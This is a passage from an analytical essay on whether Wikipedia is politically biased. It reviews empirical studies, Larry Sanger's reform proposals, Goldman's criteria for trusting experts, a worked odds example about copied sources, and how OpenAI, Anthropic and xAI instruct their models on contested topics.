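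Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned towards the Democrats. Wikipedia leaned further and was more biased. But its articles averaged 4,113 words to Britannica's 1,778, which left more room for partisan phrases, and per word Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral. The difference in slant was significant in four of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

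These articles are about six years older than the perennial sources list, so the list can't have caused the lean that Greenstein and Zhu measured. It may have increased the lean since then.

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), a Manhattan Institute report, examined how Wikipedia treats public figures. Rozado collected 1,628 politically charged terms, including the names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations, from existing lists. He took up to 200 paragraphs mentioning each term from an October 2022 copy of Wikipedia, then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate each mention as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1).

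Rozado found a "mild to moderate" tendency for Wikipedia's text to be more negative about people on the right. This was true of American presidents, members of Congress, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and of Western prime ministers. He found no such tendency for British MPs or American think tanks. Bayer (2024) reviewed the study for Wikipedia's community newspaper under the same title, *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, and credited Rozado with "ample quantitative evidence", though the answer given in the review's headline was "Perhaps".

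Negative text isn't necessarily biased. If a senator goes to prison for fraud, a fair article about him will be largely negative, and Rozado's method can't distinguish that from hostility. Because right-wing politicians may make angrier statements, he tells the model to rate how the text treats the person. But he has no way to compare people whose conduct was equally good or bad. The result for British MPs also counts against the view that Wikipedia's rules are generally hostile to conservatives, because the same rules apply to articles about MPs. Rozado suggests that British politics may be less polarised, or that some MPs share their names with other people.

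Rozado's use of GPT-3.5 as the rater is another weakness. He compared the associations between names and emotional words in Wikipedia's text with those in OpenAI's embeddings, and found a mild to moderate correlation. He takes this as a sign that Wikipedia's slant may be passing into AI systems, which would support the middle step of Musk's argument. But if OpenAI's models have absorbed that slant, GPT-3.5 might rate a neutral sentence as negative because it contains a conservative's name. Rozado could test this by repeating the ratings with placeholders instead of names.

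*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used different raters and also found Wikipedia slightly more favorable to politicians from socially liberal parties. Musk is therefore probably right that Wikipedia leans left on American politics, although the lean in these studies is modest and uneven.

Wikipedia's ratings of news outlets are much more lopsided. AllSides, a company that classifies outlets by political leaning, looked at 29 right-leaning outlets on the perennial sources list. Wikipedia's editors had rated 22 of them "generally unreliable" or worse and had reached no consensus on another five. The editors had rated 84 per cent of the left-leaning outlets "generally reliable".

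AllSides rates outlets' political leaning, not their accuracy, so these figures don't show whether the cause is the outlets' falsehoods, as White argues, or the raters' politics, as Sanger thinks. Researchers could test this by asking a politically mixed panel to check random factual claims from outlets on both sides, with the outlets' names removed.

### Larry Sanger's proposals

Sanger's *Nine Theses* sets out the most detailed plan for reforming Wikipedia. He wants it to stop describing its decisions as consensus and to let the public rate articles. He would also allow competing articles on the same subject, each written from a declared point of view. Editors would elect a legislature, and the most powerful editors would have to reveal their real names, which he says only 14.5 per cent of them do now.

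Two of the theses deal directly with sources. In *Abolish source blacklists*, Sanger proposes scrapping the perennial sources list and letting editors cite outlets such as *Breitbart* again, as long as they attribute controversial views to the people who hold them. He argues that when only a disfavoured outlet reports a fact, Wikipedia leaves it out until a favoured outlet repeats it. His examples include the laboratory theory and the story of Hunter Biden's laptop. The *Post*'s correction gives him some support on the laboratory theory.

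In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Sanger adds that articles should not take sides on divisive topics "even if one side is dominant in academia or mainstream media". He quotes a Wikipedia article's statement from June 2025 that explanations for the origin of Covid-19 such as a laboratory accident "are not supported by evidence". That month, a World Health Organization advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an origin in animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak. Wikipedia's wording was therefore somewhat too dismissive. Sanger claims that many mainstream scientists now consider a leak the most likely explanation, which goes further toward a leak than the group did.

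His rule works badly for questions that are both divisive and settled. Sanger objects to Wikipedia's statement that Donald Trump made many false and misleading statements, because Trump and many of his supporters would disagree. But people can check whether a statement is false. If the speaker's denial were enough to make the matter controversial, an encyclopedia could hardly ever report that a politician had said something untrue. Sanger also lists the articles on climate change denial and the white genocide conspiracy theory as biased.

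Sanger accepts that Wikipedia can't represent every view, because "there are many cranks in the world". He therefore also needs a way to tell a crank from a serious dissenter. Competing articles wouldn't remove that need, since somebody would still have to decide which views get their own article.

Sanger's proposal is more balanced than xAI's approach. He would keep newspapers as sources, add others and tell readers which is which. xAI told Grok to assume that the media are biased and dropped the warnings about posts on X. Sanger's attribution rule might also have kept Grokipedia from citing InfoWars without a caveat.

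### Bias that readers can see

Yasseri agrees that Wikipedia is biased, and attributes this to its volunteers as well as the press. The volunteers choose to take part, so they tend to have similar motives and often similar politics. Between 80 and 90 per cent of editors on the English site identify as male. But he points out that Wikipedia also has public edit histories and talk pages, an infrastructure "designed to make that bias visible and correctable".

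Yasseri's "visible" is better supported than his "correctable". Greenstein and Zhu found that the most heavily revised Wikipedia articles were about as neutral as Britannica's, but only after a very large number of revisions. The average article had 1,924, which was not enough to remove the difference from Britannica. Doubling an article's length increased its bias by about twice as much as doubling the number of revisions reduced it. An earlier study of about 70,000 articles by the same researchers, described in Kellogg Insight's *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, found that Wikipedia had become more neutral mainly because newer articles were less slanted or slanted the other way. Revision had contributed only slightly.

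Critics also need to be able to take part. Yasseri suggests that people who think Wikipedia is biased should join it or encourage others to, and Sanger makes the same appeal in The Blaze's *How do you solve a problem like Wikipedia*. Sanger had himself returned to editing Wikipedia, and proposed WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, a group that would add conservative and other under-represented perspectives. In 2026 Wikipedia's editors banned him indefinitely.

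Clubic's *Pourquoi Wikipedia vient de tourner le dos à l’un de ses cofondateurs* reports that Sanger had shared a link to the discussion about the group with his 91,000 followers on X. Wikipedia forbids such recruiting because anyone with a large following could otherwise win any argument. The proposal itself was not an offence, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), which defends the ban. But the procedure was messy. Ban discussions should stay open for at least 72 hours, yet Sanger was banned before then, briefly reinstated, and then banned for good. He called it mob rule. The rule he broke is sensible, but conservatives who watched Wikipedia expel its best-known critic may doubt that they could correct its bias by joining.

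### How a layperson can choose between experts

Open discussion helps most when readers can judge the arguments. Someone who doesn't understand virology may learn little from watching two virologists disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He identified five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the arguments that the experts give, and how well each answers the other's objections
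- whether other experts agree
- how independent judges rate the experts, for example by awarding them qualifications
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Track records are useful because laypeople can often check a prediction later, even if they can't follow the reasoning behind it. For example, someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look at the sky on the day an astronomer has predicted.

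Musk's argument relies mostly on bias. Goldman concedes that bias matters, and that when a whole field shares the same bias, agreement within it is weaker evidence and an outsider may struggle to notice the problem. But he treats bias as one of five kinds of evidence. An instruction that mentions only bias leaves a model without the other four. A biased expert can still have a good record and win the argument, as David Irving's opponents did by showing a court where he had misused documents.

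Goldman also explains when agreement between experts adds evidence. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, asking a hundred followers is no better than asking the guru. Another person's agreement adds evidence only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. They don't have to be completely independent, so an editor who reprints an agency story but would have rejected one with obvious mistakes adds a little evidence.

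### An example in odds

The following numbers are invented. They illustrate how copying affects the strength of evidence, and are not a model of how Grok works.

Suppose a fringe claim starts with a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1:4. Established reports contradict it, and together they would be 50 times as likely to appear if the claim were false as if it were true. Six forum posts support the claim, and each would be twice as likely to appear if it were true as if it were false.

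To combine independent pieces of evidence, multiply the odds by the strength of each. Six independent posts count 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 to 1. With the reports included, the result is:

1/4 × 1/50 × 64 = 0.32

Odds of 0.32 to 1 are a probability of 0.32 / 1.32, or 24 per cent. Without the reports, the odds are 1/4 × 64 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent.

If five of the six posts are copies of the sixth, the copies add no evidence, and all six together count only 2 to 1. The probability then drops to 1 per cent with the reports included and 33 per cent without them.

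The newspapers may also have copied one another. If their reports are partly copies and so count only 5 to 1 against the claim, the odds that it is true are 1/4 × 1/5 × 2 = 0.1, a probability of about 9 per cent.

| Weight given to the established reports | Six posts treated as independent | Six posts treated as copies of one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 against the claim | 24% | 1% |
| 5 to 1 against the claim | 76% | 9% |
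| Ignored | 94% | 33% |

The right-hand column supports part of the case for distrust. Allowing for copying among newspapers raises the probability that the claim is true from 1 to 9 per cent, so someone who counted every newspaper as independent would be much too sure that it was false. But someone who allows for copying among the newspapers and still counts all six posts in full gets 76 per cent and concludes that the claim is probably true. Discounting for copying is sound if it applies to all sources alike.

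The same calculation can account for bias. A report's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely the source is to publish it if it is true than if it is false. If a newspaper attacks a politician whatever he does, its attacks are almost worthless as evidence, but an article clearing him of wrongdoing is strong evidence. A model that treats everything in the newspaper as equally suspect will miss this difference.

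Finding out who copied whom is the difficult part in practice. Shared wording, publication dates and references to the same unnamed official are useful clues. A developer could tell a model that searches the web to look for these clues, in newspapers and on X, before it counts how many sources agree.

### What other developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published rules on evidence and contested topics. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Anthropic's are in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Neither document tells the models to presume that the press is biased or gives them a list of approved outlets.

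In its 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be factually accurate and to fairly describe significant views, "particularly those supported by reliable sources". This resembles Wikipedia's neutrality rule and also depends on someone's judgement of which sources are reliable. OpenAI says the models should normally give context on moral questions without taking a stance, but should clearly say that violations of fundamental human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

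Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people of every political view. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence mainly applies to questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

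When the facts of an atrocity are settled, both sets of rules lead to much the same answer. If a user asks how many Jews the Nazis murdered, either model should give the established figure of about six million, with historians' margin of error, and neither should present denial as the other side of a debate.

In a live policy dispute, such as whether gun laws should be stricter, both models should instead describe the main arguments fairly, report what research has found about the effects of particular laws, and by default leave the decision to the user. If someone asks Claude for its own opinion, it may acknowledge having one and politely decline to share it.

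The two approaches could diverge when a dissenter challenges an apparent expert consensus, as Cotton did in 2020. A model that prioritized views in reliable sources might have repeated the word "debunked". Anthropic puts more emphasis on following the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with experts. Claude might therefore have been more likely to notice that the origin of the virus was still unknown, but a model with that freedom can also reason badly and reject a sound consensus. xAI took the same risk when it told Grok to rely on "independent analysis". Anthropic gives Claude some guidance on when deference is reasonable. It accepts that people can depend on a doctor or an encyclopedia they can't check themselves, provided the source is reliable and their trust would change if it weren't.

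These rules describe what the companies want, and their models don't always follow them. The rules are still useful for judging an answer like the one about political violence that annoyed Musk in June 2025. Under either set, a good answer would give the available counts, name the people who made them, and explain how the result depends on which attacks are included.
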